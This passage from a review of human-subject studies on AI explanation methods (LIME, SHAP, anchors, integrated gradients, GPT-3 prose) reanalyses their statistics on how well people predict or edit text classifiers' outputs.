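Only LIME on income records produced a significant gain, raising people's accuracy at predicting the classifier to 82 percent (the confidence interval for the gain was 2.4 to 20.1 points). On film reviews, the highest accuracy was 66.5 percent, with the composite explanation, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

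Hase and Bansal also split the same responses by type of test. Before seeing explanations, students predicted the classifier's output correctly 69.7 percent of the time in forward simulation and 63.1 percent of the time in counterfactual simulation.

| Explanation | Forward simulation | p | Counterfactual simulation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 |
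| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | +9.53 ± 8.55 | .032 |
| Decision boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 |

Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation to 72.7 percent and may have lowered it slightly in forward simulation.

Weighted by the number of responses, the average effect of all five types was −0.1 points in forward simulation and +6.1 points in counterfactual simulation. If the five groups were independent, the interval around the counterfactual average would be about ±4.4 points, and that average would be better supported than either of the significant results. The groups weren't quite independent, because they answered the same items and some students took part twice, so the true interval is probably wider.

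Memory could explain the difference. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation is on the screen while the student answers. In forward simulation, the student has to learn something general from 16 explanations, remember it and apply it to new inputs, and some students said this was hard. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. They also note that LIME and anchors might have done better in forward simulation with examples chosen to cover as many kinds of input as possible. They did not do this because the other two methods have no comparable notion of coverage.

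On income records, students who saw the composite gained 0.33 points, compared with 11.25 for students who saw LIME alone, even though the composite included LIME weights along with three other explanations. The extra explanations may have made the LIME weights harder to use, or some of the gain from LIME alone may have been due to chance.

One table averages over the two kinds of simulation, and the other averages over the two kinds of data. LIME's 11.25 points on income records therefore combine forward and counterfactual simulation, and the 9.53 points for prototypes combine reviews and income records. The paper, its appendix and the slides don't give separate figures for each combination, such as LIME on income records in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal nevertheless write that LIME improved both kinds of simulation on income records, and that prototypes did "reliably well" in counterfactual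 simulation on both kinds of data.

The published averages don't establish the first claim, because very different results could produce them. Suppose the four LIME results had equal numbers of responses. LIME could have produced gains on income records of 11.5 points in forward simulation and 11 in counterfactual simulation, with gains of half a point in each on reviews. It could also have produced gains on income records of 22 points in forward simulation and 0.5 in counterfactual simulation, with a loss of 10 points in forward simulation and a gain of 11 in counterfactual simulation on reviews. Both sets of results match all four published LIME averages to within about half a point, but in the second, LIME would barely have helped with counterfactual simulation on income records.

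Pooling the two tests has already caused confusion. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which trains programs to stand in for participants, reports 81.9 percent as people's accuracy with LIME in forward simulation, but that is the income figure for both tests combined.

### Ten comparisons per table

Each table makes ten comparisons, and a result with p below .05 becomes fairly likely when there are ten chances to get one. If explanations had no effect at all and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one such result would be

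$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving .05 / 10 = .005. Neither LIME's p of .014 nor the prototypes' p of .032 is below that threshold. Equivalently, multiplying the p-values by ten gives .14 and .32, both above .05. Neither result is significant under the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction either, because the other p-values in both tables are far too large to change the outcome.

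The correction is strict, and failing it does not mean that LIME had no effect. Someone who had planned to test only LIME on income records could take the p-value of .014 at face value. But Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of .014 or less about 13 percent of the time, and at least one of .032 or less about 28 percent of the time.

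LIME may help as much on text as on tables. The difference between its two effects is 10.3 points, but combining the two intervals gives a margin of about ±13, so the true difference could easily be zero. LIME's lead over anchors on income records is similarly uncertain, at 6.2 points with a margin of about ±12.

These intervals may even be too narrow. A student answered at most 64 items in the two tests, so LIME's 179 responses on income records could have come from three people. Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the students and items, a method that tends to understate how much people differ when there are only three students.

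How large would an effect have to be for this experiment to find it? An interval of ±9 points corresponds to a standard error of 9 / 1.96, or about 4.6 points. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

$$2.8 \times 4.6 \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

With the corrected threshold of .005, an explanation has to add about 17 points to be detected reliably. One that really added 5 points would have roughly a one in five chance of reaching even the ordinary threshold, and detecting it reliably there would take six or seven times as much data. A result has to be at least 9 points to reach the ordinary threshold, so a significant result would make a 5-point effect look almost twice as large as it was.

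Studies with more people are feasible. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed about 53 participants in each of six conditions to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 320 online. But most research on explanations involves no participants. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers that tested their claims on people, about 0.7 percent of the field's papers over a decade.

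Hase and Bansal (2020) concluded cautiously from their wide intervals that many methods "may not noticeably help" and that some might help by amounts they had failed to measure. Hase (2024), in *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that several popular methods failed to improve understanding of even small networks on fairly simple tasks. The earlier wording fits the data better. Nine of the ten intervals in the first table include zero, but all ten also include a gain of 10 points, which would be well worth having.

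### Ratings of the explanations

Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the classifier gave its output, even when that output was wrong.

| Explanation | Film reviews: mean rating | Income records: mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 ± 1.47 | 5.36 ± 0.63 |
| Anchor | 3.86 ± 0.59 | 4.99 ± 0.71 |
| Prototype | 4.45 ± 1.02 | 4.20 ± 0.82 |
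| Decision boundary | 3.85 ± 0.60 | 4.61 ± 1.14 |
| Composite | 4.47 ± 0.58 | 5.10 ± 1.04 |

Students rated LIME highest and the composite second on both kinds of data. On income records, LIME also had the largest gain in accuracy. The composite had almost no gain there despite its rating of 5.10, while the decision-boundary method had a lower rating but an accuracy gain of 5 points. Students rated explanations higher when the classifier was right, by 0.3 points on reviews and 0.45 on income records, but neither difference was significant.

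Hase and Bansal found no clear sign that a student who rated an explanation highly was more likely to predict the classifier's output on the altered input correctly. On reviews, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Some students generally give higher ratings than others, so Hase and Bansal also measured each rating relative to the student's own average. On reviews, a rating one standard deviation above that average went with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points.

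These ranges are consistent with a useful relationship between ratings and accuracy. If accuracy rose by 5 points with each step on the scale, explanations rated 6 would go with about 20 points more accuracy than explanations rated 2. But the experiment does show that developers can't assume an explanation works because people like it, and Hase and Bansal's advice to be careful about relying on ratings seems right.

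### A review on which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal discuss two items from the counterfactual test in detail. In the first, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The classifier classified it as positive. It also classified the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", as positive. Students who saw LIME or prototypes gave three correct answers out of six before the explanations and five out of six after.

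The LIME weights and the starting value added up to 1.04, far above 0.5. The main positive words were "funny" and "moment", and the only important negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The sum hardly changes if "bothers" counts against the film about as much as "sucks" did, and it rises if "bothers" has no effect. The answer is "positive" in both cases, so the student did not need to know how the classifier treats the new word.

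The prototype was another lukewarm review, "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." The display marked "but" and "funny" as the important words for the match. The altered review still contained both words and still followed a complaint with a concession. A student could reasonably infer that the classifier would treat it as another mixed review that ends favorably.

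Two more correct answers out of six could easily be chance. The item is mainly useful as an example of a helpful explanation. Both explanations identified the words that led to the output, and the edit left those words in place.

### A review on which none of them helped

In the second item, the classifier called the original review positive ("A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events") and the altered version negative ("A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events"). After seeing explanations, students got only seven of 13 answers right, and no type of explanation improved accuracy over the first round.

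The anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered version replaces it with "teary", so the rule no longer applies and the student has to guess. A student who misread the rule as a necessary condition for the classifier's prediction would have correctly predicted a change, but through faulty reasoning.

LIME was misleading. Its starting value was 0.91, and the five words it listed each had a weight smaller than 0.04 in size. The edit replaced three of those words. Without them, the total is 0.91 plus two small weights, which is still above 0.83, so a student who did the arithmetic correctly would have predicted "positive" with some confidence. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the words the output depended on. The output may instead have changed because of a word the edit added, such as "devoid", which LIME's weights for the original words don't cover.

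The decision-boundary explanation came closest to giving the right kind of information. It showed that "A *sappy* film, simple in *link* but *unique* with human events" would get a negative output. This sentence replaces "bittersweet" and "rich", as the altered input does, but with different words, and it also changes "form", which the altered input keeps. To use the explanation, a student had to decide without its help whether the classifier treats "teary" like "sappy" and "vibrant" like "unique".

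The prototype was a review praising a director's "remarkable assuredness for a first-timer". It had no obvious connection with the review of a bittersweet film about human events, and the display didn't mark which words were important. The student could see that the classifier treated the two reviews as similar, but not why, or what change would make them dissimilar.

The altered sentence is also strange English. Hase and Bansal admit that many of their altered reviews are ones no real reviewer would write, but argue that a classifier gives an output for any input and that people should be able to predict those outputs too. That is fair for a test of the whole model, but using unnatural text makes the review results a poor guide to how well people would predict the classifier on ordinary reviews.

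Hase and Bansal conclude from these items that explanations should distinguish what is enough to produce an output from what the output depends on, and should show which similarities between two inputs matter to the model. In their slides, they add that individual words are probably the wrong units for explaining a text classifier.

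## SHAP, frequent words and GPT-3 text on product reviews

Hase and Bansal's experiment was too small to reliably detect a gain of 5 points on text. Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, ran the same four-phase forward test with about eight times as many people. They also tested two kinds of explanation that Hase and Bansal had not, SHAP and prose written by a language model. None of their explanations improved people's predictions. With groups this large, that result makes a gain of more than about 4 points unlikely, at least on the reviews they used.

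### A detector for reviews of chocolate bars

The classifier was meant to filter out Amazon reviews that don't help shoppers learn about the product. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues call a review "normal" if it is about the product, and "anomalous" if it describes something else or is too generic to be useful. In the experiment, the normal reviews were about chocolate bars, and the anomalous ones came from the pages for coloured pencils, a gaming mouse, a Bluetooth speaker and foot insoles.

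A language model called MPNet first turns each review into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses this list and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on reviews of chocolate bars, so it rebuilds those well and most others badly. If the rebuilding error is above a threshold, the detector labels the review "anomalous". On test sets with equal numbers of chocolate bar reviews and other reviews, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, was 92 percent, so it classified roughly 92 percent of reviews correctly.

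Each participant saw one of three types of explanation. The SHAP group saw the five words that had most influenced the output. SHAP normally colours every word in the text, but the researchers shortened the display because many participants had never seen a SHAP display before. In a review that praised a healthy snack and complained about airport prices, the most influential words were "snack" and "tasting".

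The second type was the researchers' own method. They collected the reviews that the detector had classified as normal, listed the most frequent words, and removed any that were also frequent in reviews of other products. If a new review contained a word from the list, or one close in meaning, the explanation gave that as the reason for "normal". If it contained none, the explanation gave their absence as the reason for "anomalous". The method assumes that the detector's output depends on these words, without testing this by changing the review.

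GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the third type of explanation. The researchers described the detector's task to it, then gave it each review with the detector's output and asked it to explain the decision. For example, the detector called the review "delish and filling - perfect for breakfast or a mid day snack" normal, and GPT-3 wrote that it probably did so because the review mentions good qualities of chocolate bars. This was a guess, because GPT-3 had no access to the detector itself, and it would presumably have given a plausible reason for "anomalous" too.

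### Accuracy before and after the explanations

The participants were students, professors and other staff at the researchers' university. The paper reports 241 participants, although the three groups add up to 244. Everyone studied the same 20 reviews and predicted the detector's output for the same 10 new ones, once before and once after seeing explanations for the first 20. In this table, the number after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differed.

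| Explanation | People | Before (%) | After (%) | Explanation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4 ± 14.9 | 71.9 ± 14.9 | −0.5 ± 13.8 |
| Frequent words | 78 | 76.2 ± 13.0 | 72.8 ± 13.8 | −3.4 ± 12.7 |
| GPT-3 text | 77 | 69.7 ± 15.2 | 70.1 ± 17.1 | +0.4 ± 14.3 |

With ten test reviews, each answer is worth 10 points, so a standard deviation of 13 or 14 means many people's scores rose or fell by one or two answers. The group averages vary much less. For SHAP, the standard error is 13.8 / √89, or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.4 to +2.4. The interval for GPT-3 text is −2.8 to +3.6. Hase and Bansal's intervals on film reviews were about three times as wide.

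The interval for frequent words, from −6.2 to −0.6, excludes zero, so these explanations may have done some harm. But the group that saw them had the highest score in both rounds. In the first round, before anyone had seen an explanation, it scored 6.5 points above the GPT-3 group. If part of that lead was luck, its score would probably have fallen a little even without the explanations.

The intervals allow for differences between people but not between reviews. Everyone answered questions about the same ten reviews, and an explanation that didn't help with these might have helped with another ten.

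Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also split the results by field of study, combining the three types of explanation.

| Field | People | Before (%) | After (%) | Explanation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and architecture | 87 | 76.3 | 73.9 | −2.4 ± 12.9 |
| Social and legal sciences | 77 | 72.2 | 69.5 | −2.7 ± 13.0 |
| Natural sciences | 33 | 70.9 | 75.4 | +4.5 ± 13.5 |
| Arts and humanities | 23 | 68.7 | 67.8 | −0.9 ± 19.0 |
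| Health sciences | 17 | 72.0 | 71.3 | −0.7 ± 10.3 |

Only the natural scientists improved, and there were just 33 of them, about 11 for each type of explanation. The interval around their gain runs from slightly below zero to about 9 points. Even if explanations had no effect on anyone, a change this large would appear in at least one of five such groups more than a quarter of the time. It is also not obvious why explanations would help chemists but not engineers.

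### What was left to learn

People correctly predicted 70 to 76 percent of the classifier's outputs before seeing any explanations. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues think this is because people can easily tell a review of a snack from a review of a gaming mouse. Explanations could improve predictions for only the remaining 24 to 30 percent of reviews.

The researchers balanced the reviews between normal and anomalous, so people could not score well by always giving the same answer. They did not balance the reviews by whether the detector was right. If the ten test reviews were typical, the detector was wrong on about one of them, and people could have scored about 90 percent by saying which reviews were about chocolate. To do better, they would have had to learn how the detector goes wrong, and the 20 reviews they studied probably included only one or two of its errors.

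This doesn't explain why people scored so far below 90 percent. The researchers suggest that some reviews were ambiguous, and that some people kept applying their own criteria even after repeated reminders to predict the detector's output. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports a similar problem with tabular data, where 15 of 22 people who saw SHAP explanations named a record's true label but often failed to predict the model's output.

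The definition of "anomalous" may also have misled people. Under the researchers' definition, a review such as "Great product, fast delivery" is anomalous because it is too generic. But nobody had labelled the Amazon reviews by hand, so the researchers trained the detector to treat every review of the chocolate bars as normal, presumably including many like this one. Anyone who followed the definition would therefore mispredict the detector on generic reviews. A good explanation could have corrected that mistake, but GPT-3's explanations may well have reinforced it, because its instructions contained the same definition.

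### SHAP on text that is harder to judge

SHAP did little better on a task for which people have much weaker intuitions, so its poor result can't be due only to an easy task. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) asked 36 students with a background in computer science to predict the output of programs that classify a text as written by a human or by ChatGPT. Each student saw one type of explanation for one of three detectors, in the same four phases.

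Participants can apply what they learn from one text to another only if the two have something in common, so the researchers paired each text that participants studied with a test text that had a similar explanation. This should have made the explanations more useful than in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where the examples were not matched to the test items. The last column of the table shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the explanation let them understand the detector's decision.

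| Explanation | Before (%) | After (%) | Explanation effect (points) | p | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5 | 77.8 | +2.3 | .551 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4 | 69.9 | +0.5 | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| LIME | 74.1 | 64.4 | −9.7 | .006 | 3.60 |

Twelve people per method made predictions for 18 texts each, so SHAP's gain amounts to five more correct answers out of 216. With SHAP, accuracy rose by about 7 points for one detector and just over 1 point for another, but fell by just over 1 point for the third.

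LIME made people worse at predicting all three detectors, by 7 to 11 points. The p-value of .006 is probably too low, because the test treats 18 answers from one person as if they came from 18 people, but the drop is large and consistent. LIME's explanations seem to have been poor. Schoenegger and colleagues separately combined sentences by humans and ChatGPT into single texts, ran the detectors on them, and checked which word each explanation method scored highest. If a detector classified a text as machine-written, that word should usually come from a ChatGPT sentence. The word came from the right kind of sentence 69 percent of the time with SHAP. With LIME it did so 55 percent of the time, about as often as a randomly chosen word.

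LIME's explanations also changed considerably when the researchers ran it again on the same text. People who looked for a pattern in them may have learned one that the detectors didn't follow. Readers of a film review can notice when a highlighted word has nothing to do with praise or blame, but few people know which words suggest that ChatGPT wrote a text, so they have little chance of spotting a bad explanation.

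Highlighting words with SHAP also made little difference when the highlights always favoured the right answer. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) took texts about films that a classifier had labelled correctly and coloured words in them, either by SHAP score or at random. Staff at a data science firm then labelled each text. This was not a simulation test, because people judged the text rather than the classifier.

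| Task | SHAP: correct labels (%) | Random colours: correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Horror or comedy | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| Action or drama | 80.0 | 83.0 |

People hardly needed help with the reviews. They made mistakes on about a fifth of the film genre texts, and showing them words that counted towards the correct genre didn't reduce those mistakes.

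### Which explanations people preferred

After the prediction test, Novoa-Paradela and colleagues showed participants eight more reviews, each with its output and all three types of explanation. Participants ranked the explanations from 1 (best) by how well each helped them understand the detector's reasoning, with ties allowed. The average rank was 1.6 for frequent words, 1.7 for GPT-3 text and 2.1 for SHAP. SHAP ranked last among participants from every field of study.

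People liked frequent words best, although accuracy fell most in the group that saw them. They preferred GPT-3 text to SHAP, although their effects differed by less than a point. LIME's high ratings in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment are more worrying, because people tended to agree that LIME would help them predict the detector and then predicted it worse. Hase and Bansal could not rule out a useful link between ratings and accuracy, but these two experiments give little sign of one.

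Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suspect that people found a bare list of five words unfamiliar, and suggest presenting SHAP's results in a more natural form. That might improve SHAP's ranking, but probably not people's predictions. In Hong and Roth's tests, which used a language model as the predictor, rewriting the highest-scoring evidence as fluent text gave only very small gains.

A more recent experiment on fake product reviews found an even stronger preference for prose, but it did not test whether people could predict the classifier. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people six reviews, each with highlighted words and a written explanation side by side. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (prose much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust.

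The two explanations described different classifiers. The highlighting came from a feature attribution for an existing fake-review detector, while ChatGPT classified the reviews itself and wrote the prose. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, included their answers in ChatGPT's instructions, and told it to be "convincing". For one review, ChatGPT wrote that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. That is a good reason to distrust the review, but it may not be why ChatGPT called it fake, and Naveed and colleagues did not check. ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test how convincing its prose would be when it was wrong.

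## Editing hotel reviews to change a classifier's answer

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) also worked with fake reviews. They asked 173 crowd workers to guess whether a classifier had labeled a hotel review fake or genuine, and then to edit the review to make the classifier less confident in its answer. The workers could watch the output change as they typed. No explanation made them detectably better at guessing the output, but a list of 40 words, shown together with highlights, made them much better at changing it, even when the list was no longer on the screen.

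### Reviews that people cannot judge

The first 800 reviews come from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers took 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers a dollar each to write 400 fake ones, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for them. The set later grew to 1,600 reviews, including negative ones.

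Three students who judged 160 of the original reviews were right 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 percent of the time, and only the best did clearly better than guessing. Classifiers reached almost 90 percent by using patterns that most readers miss. Genuine reviews more often contain words about the place itself, such as "location", "bathroom" and "floor", while fake ones more often mention "my husband", "vacation" or "Chicago". Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, suggest that fake reviews name the city because their writers, who are only imagining a stay, have no specific places to mention.

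The task is a good test of explanations because people have few intuitions to rely on with hotel reviews, and most of what the classifier has learned is new to them. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could do fairly well without explanations.

For the same reason, it matters little that Arora and colleagues don't report balancing the reviews by whether the classifier was right. A worker might ignore the classifier, judge whether each review is fake, and be right 60 percent of the time. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time and the two make their mistakes independently, the worker's answer will match the classifier's on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of reviews, which is close to what the workers without explanations scored.

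### Guessing, then editing

Each worker spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each training review, the worker guessed the classifier's output and then saw the real output, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, highlighted words as an explanation. The worker then had three minutes to edit the review. The output, confidence and highlights updated after each change, and the task ended early if the output flipped from "fake" to "genuine" or the reverse.

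The edited review had to describe the same experience of the hotel as the original. Workers could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add that the staff were unfriendly. Arora and colleagues threw out submissions that broke this rule or deleted half the original words. Workers earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip.

The editing task resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's open-ended version of counterfactual simulation, in which people propose the change themselves. It is practical with many participants because the classifier scores every edit automatically.

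After every two training reviews, the worker did one test review. The procedure was the same, with the output and confidence still updating live, but the worker saw no explanations. Highlights can reveal the output, and Arora and colleagues wanted to measure what people had learned from the training reviews. Alternating training and test reviews also meant that workers didn't have to remember a whole study phase, which Hase and Bansal's students had found hard.

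Lai and Tan dealt with leakage differently in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They used the same reviews but asked people to spot the fakes rather than predict the classifier's answer, and they highlighted important words in a single colour to avoid revealing which answer each word favoured. Using one colour also seems to remove most of the useful information. When Lai, Liu and Tan later compared the two designs, single-colour highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no highlights, while highlights that showed which answer each word favoured raised it from about 60 to about 70 percent.

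Arora and colleagues' workers made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. Hase and Bansal's students had 16 examples to study in the forward test. The control groups in Arora and colleagues' study saw no explanations but could edit reviews in the same way, so the study measures what explanations add to editing and cannot measure how much the editing itself helped.

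### Highlights from four sources

One classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model that multiplies each word's frequency score by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. It was right on 87.8 percent of reviews. The other was BERT, a much larger neural network from Google that takes word order and context into account. It was right on 89.8 percent.

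Arora and colleagues divided the workers into seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the linear model, one without explanations and one with highlights based on its coefficients. These highlights describe the model accurately because it uses the coefficients to compute its answer. Of the other five groups, which worked with BERT, one saw no explanations, one saw LIME and one saw integrated gradients.

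Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised integrated gradients to fix a problem with ordinary gradients. Because a gradient measures steepness, it is zero wherever the output has levelled off. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ had no influence, even though the whole output is due to it. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one:

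$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the real input, $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. For text, each word enters the network as a list of numbers, and the usual baseline sets them all to zero. A computer approximates the integral by taking 20 to 300 steps.

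A feature can score zero even though editing it would change the output. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two values, which are 1 and 3 in the real input and 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The first value is the smaller one all along that line, so it gets a score of 1 and the second value gets 0. But setting the second value to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. SHAP's method of averaging over the orders in which features are added would give each value a score of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective, but SHAP's scores would be more useful to someone deciding what to delete.

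The last two groups saw explanations from a linear "student" model, which Arora and colleagues trained to reproduce BERT's outputs, correct or not, on about 13,700 more reviews from TripAdvisor. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of these reviews. One group saw highlights based on the student's coefficients. The other saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 cue words that counted most towards "fake" and the 20 that counted most towards "genuine". This list was a global explanation, the same for every training review.

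### Better at changing the output, no better at guessing it

In this table, confidence reduction is the average fall, in percentage points, in the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Flipped in training (%) | Flipped at test (%) | Confidence reduction in training | Confidence reduction at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
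| Linear: coefficients | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT: none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT: student's coefficients | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT: student's coefficients and cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Workers guessed the output correctly between 53 and 61 percent of the time, and no explanation made a significant difference. The student's coefficients came closest, with an estimated effect of 3.4 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 8.8, so a modest gain is still possible. The scores combine all 30 guesses, including the first ones, which workers made before they had seen any explanation. If a group improved steadily, its combined score would show only about half of its final improvement.

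Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their workers could test any idea they had about the classifier. The result is even more striking for the linear model, since anyone who knew all its coefficients and could do the arithmetic would predict every output. Applying the student model perfectly would match BERT on about 88 percent of reviews. At least some of the information people needed was available, but they couldn't absorb enough of it from 20 highlighted reviews or couldn't combine what they had absorbed.

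For editing, Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of each explanation with a model that allows for differences between sets of reviews:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\,x_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}\,x_{\text{cohort}}$$

Here $y$ is the measure, such as the share of reviews flipped, $\beta_0$ is its level without explanations, and $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the effect of an explanation. Each group contained five cohorts with different test reviews, and $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ accounts for some cohorts having harder reviews than others. The two $x$ terms mark which explanation a worker got and which cohort they were in. The next table gives the effects in the test phase, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

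| Explanation | Reviews flipped at test | Confidence reduction at test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: coefficients | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT: LIME | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT: student's coefficients | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT: student's coefficients and cue words | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

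Only the group with cue words did clearly better than its control group at test. Its members flipped the classifier's answer on about 79 of 250 test reviews, less than a third, compared with about 31 for workers who had seen no explanations. The statistical model doesn't account for differences between individual workers, so the intervals may be too narrow, but this effect is more than four standard errors from zero and would still be clear with much wider intervals.

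The paper is inconsistent about the linear model. In the text, Arora and colleagues write that its coefficients increased the confidence reduction at test by 3.0 points, with a p-value below .05, and their abstract and conclusion also report this effect. Their table of estimated effects gives 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, and marks the result only as p below .1. The interval implies a p-value of about .07. The discrepancy may come from the method, because simply comparing the two groups' averages, without allowing for cohorts, gives a p-value of about .02. The table is more reliable, since the purpose of the statistical model was to allow for cohorts. The coefficients may have had a small lasting benefit, but the study doesn't establish one.

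Arora and colleagues also overstate the evidence for showing the student model's coefficients without the cue words. They write that these coefficients helped people lower BERT's confidence both in training and at test, but the effect at test is again significant only at p < .1.

### Where people edited

An explanation might get poor results because people ignored it. Arora and colleagues checked this by recording how often workers edited one of the top 20 percent of highlighted words in a review. Random edits would have fallen on these words about 20 percent of the time. Depending on the explanation, these words made up 43 to 57 percent of workers' first deletions and 43 to 67 percent of their first replacements. The share across all edits was lower, between 32 and 49 percent, perhaps because people tried the highlighted words first and then moved on to others.

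The 20 percent figure is probably too low a baseline, because people who see no highlights don't pick words at random and may well choose phrases such as "my husband" or "absolutely fantastic". Arora and colleagues give no figures for the control groups. Still, the gap is large enough that the highlights very likely guided people's edits.

Workers used LIME's highlights the most, choosing a highlighted word for 67 percent of their first replacements, but these highlights helped the least. Workers with LIME flipped BERT's answer on 14.4 percent of training reviews, compared with 15.0 percent for workers with no highlights. The highlights were on the screen during these edits, so forgetting cannot explain the result. A more likely explanation is that LIME often picked words that had little effect on BERT's output. Edits to its highlighted words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words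 highlighted by integrated gradients or the student's coefficients.

Integrated gradients raised flips by 8.8 points and confidence reduction by 6.7 during training, when people could see it, but both gains almost disappeared at test. The score it gives a word depends on the rest of the review and can be high in one review and low in the next, so a score that a worker remembers may no longer apply. The student model gives a word the same coefficient in every review, which probably makes its highlights easier to learn from, even though it only imitates BERT.

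Lai and colleagues found a similar advantage for simple models when they trained people to detect fake reviews. Explanations from a linear model helped people more than explanations from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate. They also asked 16 students to think aloud while judging reviews. Of the 12 who had studied highlighted examples, 7 relied on memorised words or pattern-matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Participants who had studied written guidelines complained that there were too many to remember.

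A list of the right words should help people who would memorise words anyway, and the workers who had one continued to use it after it disappeared. Cue words appeared in 17.1 percent of their insertions in training and 18.2 percent at test, and in 21.2 percent of their deletions in training and 23.7 percent at test. Highlights can only mark words already in the review, so they mostly suggest what to delete, while the list also suggests what to add. For example, a worker who wants BERT to call a review genuine can delete "Chicago" and mention the bathroom.

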